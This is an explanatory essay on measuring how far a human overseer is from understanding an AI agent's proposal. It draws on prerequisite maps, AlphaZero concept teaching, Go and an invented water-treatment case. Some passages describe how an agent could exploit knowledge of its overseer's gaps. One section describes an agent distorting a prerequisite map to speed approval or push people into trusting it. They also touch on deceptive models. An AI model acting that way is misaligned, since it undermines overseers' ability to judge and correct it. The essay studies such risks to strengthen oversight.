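Withdrawals fell in all three courses, but the comparison is before-and-after, with no control group. In 2007 the university also introduced a course to prepare students for calculus, which may have taken in many of those who would otherwise have withdrawn. Students who scored too low could retake the test or study with ALEKS first, so some may have been better prepared when they started. The figures also change a lot between 2007 and 2008, which suggests that other factors affected them.

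Enrollment also shifted from Business Calculus to the course for experienced students, so some of the fall in Business Calculus withdrawals may reflect smaller classes. The fall in withdrawals from the experienced course is more convincing, because enrollment there rose. But that improvement may have come from replacing a general test with one on the relevant mathematics, whether or not the new test used a prerequisite map.

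A health board could use the same approach to choose an overseer. If one member has two items left to learn and another has twenty, giving the decision to the first would probably save more time than any improvement in teaching the second.

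## Teaching people concepts that a machine found

A board can compare how many items each member has left to learn only if someone knows what the items are. Teachers understood school algebra, and Navy experts understood computer networks, long before anyone built tutoring programs for these subjects. But an AI agent may base a proposal on a pattern that no person has noticed, in which case there is no textbook to map, no expert to question and no record of how long earlier students took. The best evidence on what people can learn in this situation comes from board games, where some programs play far better than any human.

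### Finding concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. It still developed many of the concepts that people use, and *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could detect them in its neural network.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked instead for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, and tried to teach them to chess grandmasters. The final version appeared in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. Most of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, which built AlphaZero but has not released it, so outsiders can't repeat the search.

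AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. Each layer of the network turns a chess position into a list of numbers, called activations. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a list of weights, one for each activation. The weighted sum of the activations is a score for how strongly the concept is present.

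To find a concept that nobody had named, they compared the line of play that the search preferred with a line it considered worse. They looked for weights that gave the preferred line at least as high a score at every move:

minimize ‖v‖₁ such that v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every move t

Here v is the list of weights, and zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activations at move t on the preferred and the worse line. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and keeping it small makes most of the weights zero. An all-zero v would satisfy every inequality, so a further condition has to exclude it. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

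Suppose a layer has only three numbers, (2, 1, 5) on the preferred line and (3, 4, 3) on the worse one. The preference could reflect a low first number, a low second number or a high third number. If another pair of positions gives (3, 4, 6) and (1, 2, 2), only the high third number fits both. The two layers that Schut and colleagues used have 16,384 numbers each, so they needed many such comparisons. They chose these layers because AlphaZero's games produced more varied activation patterns there than grandmasters' games did.

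They also focused on positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo chess rating scale, so the stronger one should score about 61 percent against the other. The concepts behind these disagreements probably emerged late in training.

Two filters then removed most of the candidates:

- **Teachability.** Schut and colleagues collected other positions that fitted the same weights and used some of them to train a weaker version of AlphaZero. A concept was worth keeping only if this helped the weaker version with positions it had not seen. The filter removed 97.6 percent of the concepts.
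- **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each concept's weights from patterns in AlphaZero's games, and again from patterns in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the better fit however many patterns they used. This removed another 27.1 percent of what was left.

Out of 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both. The novelty filter measures only what people play, so a plan that grandmasters understand but avoid could still count as new.

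### What four grandmasters learned

All four grandmasters in the study had won world championship titles. Each solved four puzzles per concept for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and then solved four new puzzles per concept. Nobody explained the concepts in words or told them which puzzles shared a concept.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, then retreats to e3 when a black pawn advances to attack it. This seems to waste a move, but the pawn's advance weakens the protection around Black's king. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

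The table shows how many puzzles each grandmaster solved, counting an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.32 for eight rises, two falls and a net gain of 11 puzzles. The average gain is still more than twice that minimum, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the result is less certain than they report.

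The study also had no control group. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster might have learned to distrust the natural move, which would help with any puzzle of this kind. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think that players at this level look for surprising moves anyway. They could have checked by showing other grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions. They made this comparison for the weaker network, but recruiting more players at world-champion level would have been harder. They assigned the puzzles to the two tests at random, but each test had only four puzzles per concept, so one set could easily have been harder than the other.

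Matching AlphaZero's moves is a reasonable measure of success in chess, because its results show that it plays better than people. Agreement with an agent would be a poor measure for an overseer. If the health board's chair agreed with her agent more often after a lesson, she might understand it better or just be more deferential. To distinguish the two, a test would have to include proposals that the agent got wrong.

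The grandmasters' long training also limits the result. Schut and colleagues chose them because the concepts might lie in their zone of proximal development, the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for what a learner can do with help but not yet alone. This is similar to an outer fringe. The grandmasters therefore probably had nearly all the prerequisites. The experiment suggests that an expert can be one step away from a concept with no name and no curriculum, but a club player might have hundreds of items to learn first.

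The concepts often combined familiar ideas in ways that break the usual rules of good play, so the step that even experts were missing may not have been a wholly new idea. Schut and colleagues conjecture that people develop fixed expectations about which ideas suit which positions. If so, the grandmasters had to give up some of those expectations as well as learn something new.

### A weaker model in place of the learner

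The teachability filter is useful beyond chess because it tests a lesson before any person spends time on it. It has four stages:

1. Collect examples of the concept.
2. Choose a weaker model that usually gets them wrong.
3. Train it on some of the examples.
4. Test it on the rest, and compare it with a copy trained on unrelated examples.

Schut and colleagues chose as their student the latest saved version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on fewer than 20 percent of a concept's positions. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, the student did as well on the concept as it would have after 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training. Copies trained on random positions improved much less. An agent could use the same procedure to test hundreds of explanations on weaker models and show its overseer only the most successful.

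This assumes that whatever is a short step for the weaker model is also a short step for a person. The chess study doesn't test the assumption, because the grandmasters saw only concepts that had passed the filter. They improved on eight out of 13, but they might have done just as well on the rejected ones. To find out, researchers would have to teach people concepts from both groups and check whether the filter predicted which ones they learned.

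There are reasons to doubt that it would. The grandmasters and the weaker network started at similar levels, since both rarely chose AlphaZero's move. But the network, unlike a person, was an earlier stage of AlphaZero with the same internal structure, and was already on course to learn the concept through further training.

Strong programs may also organize chess differently from people. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts, such as control of the center, with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers but only 50 to 65 percent in its deeper layers, which make it play so well.

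*Grounding Before Generalizing* (2026) compared how people and language models carry what they have learned into a new task with the same causal structure. People needed an average of 20.7 attempts without earlier experience and 13.9 with it. Gemini 3 Flash was the only model whose overall improvement was statistically significant, from 9.1 attempts to 7.3. Experience helped people find even their first solution sooner, but it helped the models only from the second solution onwards. These models were not retrained on examples, as the weaker AlphaZero was, so the comparison is indirect.

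Cui and colleagues found that language models often solve a problem but fail its prerequisites, which also suggests that a weaker model may be a poor stand-in for a human learner. *Agentic-imodels* (2026), which uses language models to judge how easy other models are to interpret, acknowledges that it is unclear how well such tests measure what humans can understand. For now, a weaker model seems useful for discarding lessons that teach nothing, but its success should not be counted as the overseer's progress.

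### How Go players changed after 2016

The chess study followed four people for a few dozen puzzles, but the board game Go has records of a whole profession. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play its most famous move, the 37th of the second game. A year later it beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, 3–0. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes him as saying that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go."

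*Computers and chess masters* reports Choi and colleagues' finding that the quality of players' decisions was fairly stable until early 2017, when a strong program became freely available. The improvement exceeded half a percentage point within a year and leveled off at about two percentage points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

The timing alone doesn't prove that the program caused the improvement, so Shin and colleagues looked at Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to it. These players did not improve significantly, while players with access did. Army life could have held them back in other ways, but the comparison makes it less likely that a general rise in standards explains the improvement.

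It is harder to tell how much the players understood. Since 2017, human moves have matched those of a program like AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's self-taught successor, much more often, and copying could explain this. Players already tended to choose moves because they were popular. Shin and colleagues argue that the programs also improved players' reasoning and encouraged them to try new moves. Games in which an opponent soon leaves the familiar sequence could help distinguish copying from better reasoning, since a player who has only memorized a move may not know how to continue.

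Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analyzed 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024 and found that superhuman Go programs caused only a modest and short-lived disruption in opening moves. His measures focus on the first two moves of each game, so they would miss new ideas that appear later.

These figures suggest that a profession may need a year or two to learn what a much stronger program can teach it, even when the program is free and its advice is easy to test in play. An overseer can't use them to estimate how many minutes a new concept takes to learn, because they combine many concepts and describe professionals who could study with the program every day.

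### Models that explain their own concepts

The chess grandmasters had to work out the ideas from examples because AlphaZero can't discuss them the way a language model can. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that models can now explain their actions in English and suggests that this may help people learn faster from them, although this is still a hope.

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a model should keep a record of what its user knows and use it to choose what to explain next. The record could be informal, as when a chatbot remembers that the user has never heard of gravitational waves. It could also be a graph of what the user understands and finds confusing, much like a knowledge state on a prerequisite graph. In a hypothetical example, a chess program finds that a player understands sacrifices but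 struggles with complex positional play. It then chooses a new concept slightly beyond what the player already understands and designs puzzles that lead to it.

The proposal depends on a cooperative model, because an agent's information about which items its overseer lacks also indicates which flaws she is unlikely to notice. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may be unsuitable for a deceptive model, and for high-stakes uses they recommend methods that examine a model's internals. They also suggest questioning a model while altering its internals, since a deceptive model would then have to keep its false account consistent with what the researchers can see.

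*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that an explanation built through conversation depends on the questions the user happens to ask, which makes it hard to reproduce or compare with others. Two board members could question the same agent and get different accounts of its proposal. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model write a summary at the end. The board could then compare summaries, but a fluent summary can still misstate how the model reached its conclusion.

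Language may be another obstacle. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people need new words for concepts that only machines have. They concede that a longer description in ordinary words may exist, but compare relying on it to describing a house every time instead of saying "house". A short name might help an overseer hold the idea in mind as one chunk, but she would still have to learn its prerequisites. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it.

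A language model stores each word as a list of numbers. Their method adds a new word and adjusts only its numbers until prompts containing it produce the desired kind of response. In one test, Google's Gemma model rated its own answers, and the new word came to stand for the ones it rated highly. When prompted for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma rated its answers 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when prompted for "extremely not" good ones. The difference is small, and the test didn't involve teaching the word to a person.

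In a follow-up paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked models to describe such words in ordinary language. They tested each description by putting it in a model's prompt and checking whether it produced the same behavior as the concept. Some descriptions contained "machine-only synonyms", words that seem to people unrelated to the concept but have the same effect on a model. So an explanation can work on a model standing in for the learner and still mean nothing to the overseer.

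So researchers have to test explanations on people as well. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes an online experiment with a more suitable measure than the one in the chess study. One group saw reasoning that a language model had written with the user in mind, and the other saw its standard reasoning. The researchers recorded how often people correctly judged an answer to be right or wrong, and how often their feedback led the model to correct a mistake. Someone who accepted every answer would misjudge all the wrong ones. To use this measure for a concept that only a machine has, researchers would need cases where they can establish the right answer independently, for example by waiting to see whether a forecast comes true.

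## Working out an estimate for an overseer

When an agent's proposal rests on concepts that specialists already know, someone can list those concepts, draw their prerequisite graph, test the overseer on them and count the ones they don't know. The case below is invented, including its graph and test results.

An AI agent runs a water company's treatment works. It asks the duty engineer to approve switching the disinfectant in the town's pipes from chlorine to chloramine, a compound of chlorine and ammonia. The engineer has spent his career on pumps and pipes and knows little chemistry.

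The agent argues that chlorine fades before the water reaches the last streets, and that a higher dose would create more by-products than the law allows. Chloramine fades more slowly and forms fewer by-products. It is a weaker disinfectant, but the treatment works will still kill the microbes with chlorine, and chloramine only has to stop them growing back in the pipes. Leftover ammonia can feed bacteria that turn it into nitrite, so the agent will watch the test results and go back to chlorine for a few weeks if nitrite forms.

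### A map of 30 items

Following Gagné's advice, the table lists each item as something a person can do.

| | Item | Direct prerequisites | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Converting units of concentration | none | mastered |
| 2 | Calculating a dose from a flow | 1 | mastered |
| 3 | Calculating how long water has been in the pipes | none | mastered |
| 4 | Reading averages and ranges from samples | none | mastered |
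| 5 | Calculating repeated percentage losses | none | mastered |
| 6 | Interpreting a pH value | none | mastered |
| 7 | Balancing a simple chemical reaction | none | mastered |
| 8 | Expressing what share of microbes a treatment kills | none | mastered |
| 9 | Explaining why tap water needs some leftover disinfectant | 1 | mastered |
| 10 | Estimating how much chlorine organic matter uses up | 9 | mastered |
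| 11 | Calculating killing power from concentration and time | 1, 8 | missing |
| 12 | Separating disinfection at the works from protection in the pipes | 9, 11 | missing |
| 13 | Predicting the chlorine left at the last street | 3, 5, 10 | mastered |
| 14 | Explaining how by-products form | 10 | mastered |
| 15 | Predicting by-products from dose and time in the pipes | 3, 14 | mastered |
| 16 | Comparing by-products with the legal limit | 4, 15 | mastered |
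| 17 | Showing why a higher chlorine dose won't work | 13, 16 | mastered |
| 18 | Explaining how chlorine and ammonia combine | 7 | missing |
| 19 | Calculating the ratio of chlorine to ammonia | 2, 18 | missing |
| 20 | Predicting what happens when that ratio is too high | 6, 19 | missing |
| 21 | Comparing the killing power of chlorine and chloramine | 11, 18 | missing |
| 22 | Using a reaction rate | 5, 7 | missing |
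| 23 | Correcting a reaction rate for temperature | 22 | missing |
| 24 | Comparing a trial district with an unchanged one | 4 | mastered |
| 25 | Judging how fast chloramine fades in these pipes | 9, 18, and either 23 or 24 | missing |
| 26 | Calculating the leftover ammonia | 19 | missing |
| 27 | Explaining how bacteria turn ammonia into nitrite | 26 | missing |
| 28 | Spotting this early in test results | 4, 27 | missing |
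| 29 | Deciding when to go back to chlorine | 28 | missing |
| 30 | Following the whole case for the change | 12, 17, 20, 21, 25, 29 | missing |

A person can reach item 25 either by using reaction rates to calculate how fast chloramine fades or by looking at what happened in a district that tried it.

A colleague tests the engineer on new problems, without the agent's help. The engineer solves a problem on item 17, so the map implies he has also mastered its ten direct and indirect prerequisites. He fails two problems on item 18, which rules out mastery of the nine items that depend on it. He also fails items 11 and 22 twice each, which rules out 12 and 23, and he solves one problem each on items 2, 6, 7, 8 and 24. After twelve problems, the colleague has classified all 30 items.

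The engineer lacks 12 items on the route through the trial district and 14 on the route through reaction rates, so his explanatory distance is 12. College Algebra students in ALEKS needed roughly 13 minutes per item. If a fairly fast learner is twice as fast as a fairly slow one, a reasonable range is 9 to 18 minutes per item. The engineer would then need between 1 hour 48 minutes and 3 hours 36 minutes, or at most one afternoon.

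### How far errors move the answer

Suppose the map omits two prerequisites that he lacks. Item 20 requires telling free chlorine from chlorine bound to ammonia in a test result, and item 29 requires knowing how temperature affects bacterial growth. Suppose also that he solved the problem on item 8 only because he remembered a similar one, and that each item on the map is as large as three ALEKS items.

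| Error | Missing items | Fast learner | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 1 h 48 min | 3 h 36 min |
| Two prerequisites missing from the map | 14 | 2 h 6 min | 4 h 12 min |
| Item 8 wrongly credited | 13 | 1 h 57 min | 3 h 54 min |
| Items three times as large | 12 | 5 h 24 min | 10 h 48 min |
| All three errors | 15 | 6 h 45 min | 13 h 30 min |

The highest figure is 7.5 times the lowest. Item size accounts for a factor of 3, learning speed for a factor of 2, and errors in the map and the test for only 1.25. Item size is also the easiest to check, because once the engineer has learned three items, his colleague can usually tell whether each one takes him 15 minutes or 45.

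The errors in the map and the test matter more than their small effect on the hours suggests, because the table assumes that someone notices them. If nobody does, he may get stuck on item 11, which requires item 8. Or he may finish the list and still not be able to tell from a test result that the mixture has gone wrong.

### The nearest existing work

No published study seems to have applied knowledge space theory or prerequisite graphs to the human oversight of AI. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) uses a prerequisite graph in a simulation to limit what an agent can discover. The agent can test a hypothesis only after establishing the facts it presupposes. Cui and colleagues used knowledge space theory to examine language models' knowledge. *A Knowledge Space for the Upskilling of Management Professionals* (Negură, 2025)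 applies the theory to people, but it covers what managers should learn about AI rather than how to judge an agent's decision.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) measures the gap between an overseer and an AI as a difference in Elo ratings, which helps predict how often oversight will succeed but doesn't show what to teach the overseer. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight a process needs and how much it gets. It counts expertise as part of the capacity for oversight, and a prerequisite map could break that expertise down into items.

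*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) makes the closest proposal. Independent auditors would choose pieces of work at AI companies and question the people responsible, much as examiners question a doctoral student. The questioning would happen at short notice, and those people couldn't use AI to analyze the work or produce answers. If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work until they had closed the gap in their understanding.

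Bodkin and colleagues also studied code review in open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and June 2026, human reviewers' comments per line fell to 36 percent of their earlier rate for code with detectable AI use and to 46 percent for other code. This suggests that reviewers are paying less attention, though it doesn't measure what they understand.

Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at a leading AI company. An estimate of explanatory distance comes before people accept the work, early enough to change who decides, while an audit would come afterward. An audit could complement the estimate by showing whether people who had learned every item on a map understood what they approved.

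### Judging a proposal and mastering its field

A person can often judge work they couldn't have done, but the map is built as if the engineer must follow the agent's whole argument. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, argue that oversight requires a minimum level of understanding that falls well short of mastery. In their view, a software developer can forget the syntax of a language but must be able to reason about how a program could fail and what must stay true while it runs. A doctor may rely on AI for a diagnosis but must be able to list the alternatives, notice contradictions and recognize when to call for help. This is a position paper, and it doesn't measure that minimum.

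Bodkin and colleagues set a similar standard for their audits. Contributors need to thoroughly understand the design, the behavior of the software and the process that led to it, and to know the results well. They don't have to explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what the field already knows.

Less demanding standards might not reduce the engineer's explanatory distance much. If a laboratory he trusts vouches for the claims behind items 20 and 21, he can skip them, but he still has ten items to learn. To judge the plan, he needs the items on recognizing trouble and knowing when to go back to chlorine, which depend on most of the chemistry.

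Judging can also require items that the argument leaves out. In some old lead pipes, chlorine maintains a layer of lead oxide that keeps lead out of the water. Chloramine is a weaker oxidant, so the layer can dissolve after the switch. The engineer would need perhaps three more items to assess this danger, which brings the total for judging to 13, one more than he needs to follow the argument. A map made from the agent's argument would not include these items because the agent never mentioned lead.

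Deciding which items the overseer needs therefore takes someone who already knows the chemistry. But one specialist can do this for many overseers, and researchers can test the specialist's answer. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) discusses Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which calls for overseers of high-risk systems to understand what those systems can and can't do. A regulator could check this with a list of completed training courses, or it could observe whether overseers catch wrong outputs. The water company could run the second kind of check with a set of proposals, some containing planted flaws. If people who know how lead oxide forms catch more of the flaws than people who don't, that item belongs on the map.

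A more radical objection is that judging work may require as much knowledge as doing it. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, argues that a narrow tool leaves its user a separate job, such as adding context that the tool lacks. A general-purpose AI takes over the analysis, so a person can check the analysis properly only by repeating it.

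Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, offers a partial answer. He had AI systems build a mobile app in a programming language he didn't know. He could check whether the app did what he wanted by trying each function. He couldn't verify the reasons for the technical choices, but he could read and challenge them. He proposes that every important choice should come with the condition that would have reversed it. The agent might say, for example, that it would keep chlorine if chloramine in the trial district fell below a certain level at the last street. The engineer could check this himself with far fewer than 12 new items.

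Lumbroso presents his episodes as illustrations, not controlled evidence. The method also works best when a mistake shows up quickly and does little harm. He could test his app by tapping a button, but the engineer can't let the town drink the water to find out about lead. For decisions like this one, the objection still largely holds.

### A map without learners

Doignon and Falmagne say that building the ALEKS maps takes an enormous amount of work, even with answers from many students. A new proposal may have only one overseer, so nobody can calculate failure rates or run a teaching experiment on each arrow in the few days available.

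However, most of a new argument may rest on old material. In the engineer's map, the arithmetic, hydraulics and basic chemistry are in textbooks, and teachers have seen many people learn them. Even the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas relied on decades of ordinary chess. A mapmaker can therefore concentrate on the few items that nobody has taught before.

A few learners can also reveal a serious error. Suppose three of the engineer's colleagues have mastered every listed prerequisite of item 28, and all three fail to learn it. The ALEKS failure rate in elementary school mathematics is roughly 7 percent. If each colleague had that chance of failing for unrelated reasons, all three would fail about once in 3,000 times. The map probably lacks a prerequisite, or the explanation is bad. The company shouldn't rely on the estimate until someone has found the cause.

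Small trials like this are too slow if the subject changes quickly. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that each jump in an AI's abilities requires more skill from its overseers and takes away the practice that would help them gain it. The engineer might learn all 12 items and then receive a proposal that requires 12 others. But chemistry doesn't change when the agent improves, so what he has learned should leave him less to learn for later proposals about the same pipes.

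### When the agent draws the map

The agent knows its own argument best, so it is the obvious choice to draw the map, but it also has something to gain. It could change the distance in either direction without including a false statement. If it combined items 18, 19, 20 and 26 into "chloramine chemistry" and items 27, 28 and 29 into "controlling nitrite", the engineer's distance would fall from 12 to 7, and he might approve the change after a short briefing. If it instead split each missing item into five, the distance would rise to 60, which might persuade the company to give up and trust the agent.

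An honest agent can also mislead, because language models often fail to identify what a student can learn next. Kim and colleagues note that a model's picture of its user may also affect its behavior in subtle and unwanted ways. The agent's lessons may persuade people without informing them. Lumbroso cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

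The company can ask two specialists to draw maps independently. They should do this before they see the agent's version. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own, and the same is probably true of maps.

Two independent maps can also give a rough idea of what both have missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting how many animals turn up in both. Suppose that one specialist lists 28 items, the other lists 25, and 20 items appear on both lists:

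estimated total = 28 × 25 / 20 = 35

The two lists together contain 33 different items, so about two more are probably missing from both. If both specialists learned from the same textbook, they will tend to miss the same items, and the number missing from both will be higher.

Random checks are another safeguard. Someone other than the agent could pick links from the map and test each by trying to teach the later item to people who lack the earlier one. If a share f of the links is wrong, then

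chance of finding at least one wrong link in n checks = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Bodkin and colleagues use this arithmetic to decide how many audits a company needs. If a tenth of the links are wrong, 22 checks give a 90 percent chance of finding at least one wrong link, and 44 give a 99 percent chance. But checking the listed links can't reveal links that the agent left out. To find those, the checker has to pick items instead, teach them to people who have mastered only the listed prerequisites, and see who gets stuck.

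The cheapest check is to compare prerequisite maps from several language models. Steiner and Hochweber ran their whole benchmark for about $35. No single model could serve as the judge. When the models had to work out the prerequisites themselves, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest score overall but the highest on the tasks about slope. Models can also all give the same wrong answer, especially if they were trained on similar texts. It makes more sense to have people check the links on which the models differ.

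These safeguards make it harder for an agent to distort a map, but they take time and need specialists. If specialists are already involved, the company may prefer to let them make the decision.

### Gaps that a count of items misses

The engineer could master every item and still lack a fact, such as how many houses have lead pipes. He might find that number in a minute, or the company might have no record of it. Learning more chemistry doesn't help in either case, so an estimate should list missing facts separately.

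He could also understand everything and still disagree, perhaps because he thinks even a small risk to a few households outweighs better protection for the last streets. The count doesn't measure such disagreement, but it is still useful, because if he objects after learning all 12 items, the agent can't attribute his objection to ignorance.

Old knowledge that has become wrong is a harder problem because the count does not reflect it. For twenty years the engineer has added chlorine whenever a reading was low. In water treated with chloramine, this upsets the ratio of chlorine to ammonia and can destroy the disinfectant, so the reading may fall further.

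A mapmaker who knows about the habit can allow for it. Item 20 already covers what happens when the ratio is too high, and a good test problem would be one the old rule gets wrong, such as what to do about a low reading. This works only for misconceptions that someone has thought of. It also doesn't show how long the overseer will take to give up the rule, which could be much longer than the 9 to 18 minutes allowed for an ordinary item.

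Amornbunchornvej models two agents who use the same word but represent the concept differently. In the model, the misunderstanding affects only that concept, and the agent who makes it can't detect it until the two act differently. At a water company, for example, the engineer and the AI might both talk about "the chlorine reading" when he means free chlorine and the AI means all chlorine, including what is bound to ammonia. He would truthfully say he understands the term, so nobody would add it to his list. Working a problem with real readings would expose the difference, because the two meanings give different answers.

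### What the estimate could decide

An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of seven is too rough for a precise timetable, but it can help a board decide whether to explain the proposal now, teach the overseer first, find an overseer with less to learn, or postpone the action.

| Estimate | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| One or two items missing | Explain now and test the overseer on a new problem |
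| Even a slow learner has enough time | Teach first |
| Even a fast learner doesn't have enough time | Find a nearer overseer or postpone |
| Only a fast learner has enough time | Teach three items, measure the time and estimate again |

Suppose the engineer has four hours before the agent needs an answer. His estimated learning time ranges from under two hours to more than thirteen, so he starts learning. The first three items take 40 minutes each. At that rate all 12 would take eight hours, so he should stop and look for someone closer.

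The company's laboratory has a chemist who has never worked on the pipe network. She lacks items 3, 13, 15, 16, 17 and 30, so she is six steps from the conclusion. The engineer has mastered all of these except the conclusion, so he can teach her the other five. At 40 minutes an item, she would need the full four hours, but the engineer has already used two of them. She could finish only if the items about pipes are smaller than the chemistry items. She is also more likely than the engineer to ask about lead.

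The chemist and the engineer could instead approve the change together, since between them they have mastered everything except the conclusion. Bodkin and colleagues would accept this for an audit, as long as someone responsible understands each important aspect. The risk is that neither sees how the parts interact. For example, the chemist may not realize how long the water stands in the pipes, and the engineer may not realize that this gives the bacteria time to grow.

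Specialists can also help without understanding the whole case. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) note that a cardiologist can say an illness is unrelated to the heart without knowing what the illness is. They show that many such partial judgments can be used to evaluate and train AI systems even when nobody knows the right answer. A company could collect vetoes in the same way. If the chemist finds a fatal flaw in the chemistry, the company can reject the proposal without anyone learning about the pipes. But if no specialist objects, the proposal could still fail for a reason outside any one specialist's field.

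The nearer overseer could also be another AI that the company trusts more. Engels tested this in four games where a weaker system oversees a stronger one, and estimated how often a chain of overseers would succeed. With a gap of 400 Elo points between the first overseer and the final system, the estimated success rate was 52 percent for debate and 9 to 14 percent for the other three games. A trusted AI might help the engineer find flaws, but these rates are far too low for it to replace him.

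If nobody is near enough, the company can wait, but not indefinitely, because waiting leaves the last streets with too little disinfectant. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists factors that affect whether an overseer can realistically intervene, including the effort required, the consequences of delay, the urgency and the harm that could follow from doing nothing.

It could approve a smaller change in the meantime. A trial in one district without lead pipes would expose fewer people to a mistake, and the company could end it if the nitrite readings rose. The trial would also provide the measurements the engineer needs for item 25, while he spends the extra weeks learning the rest.
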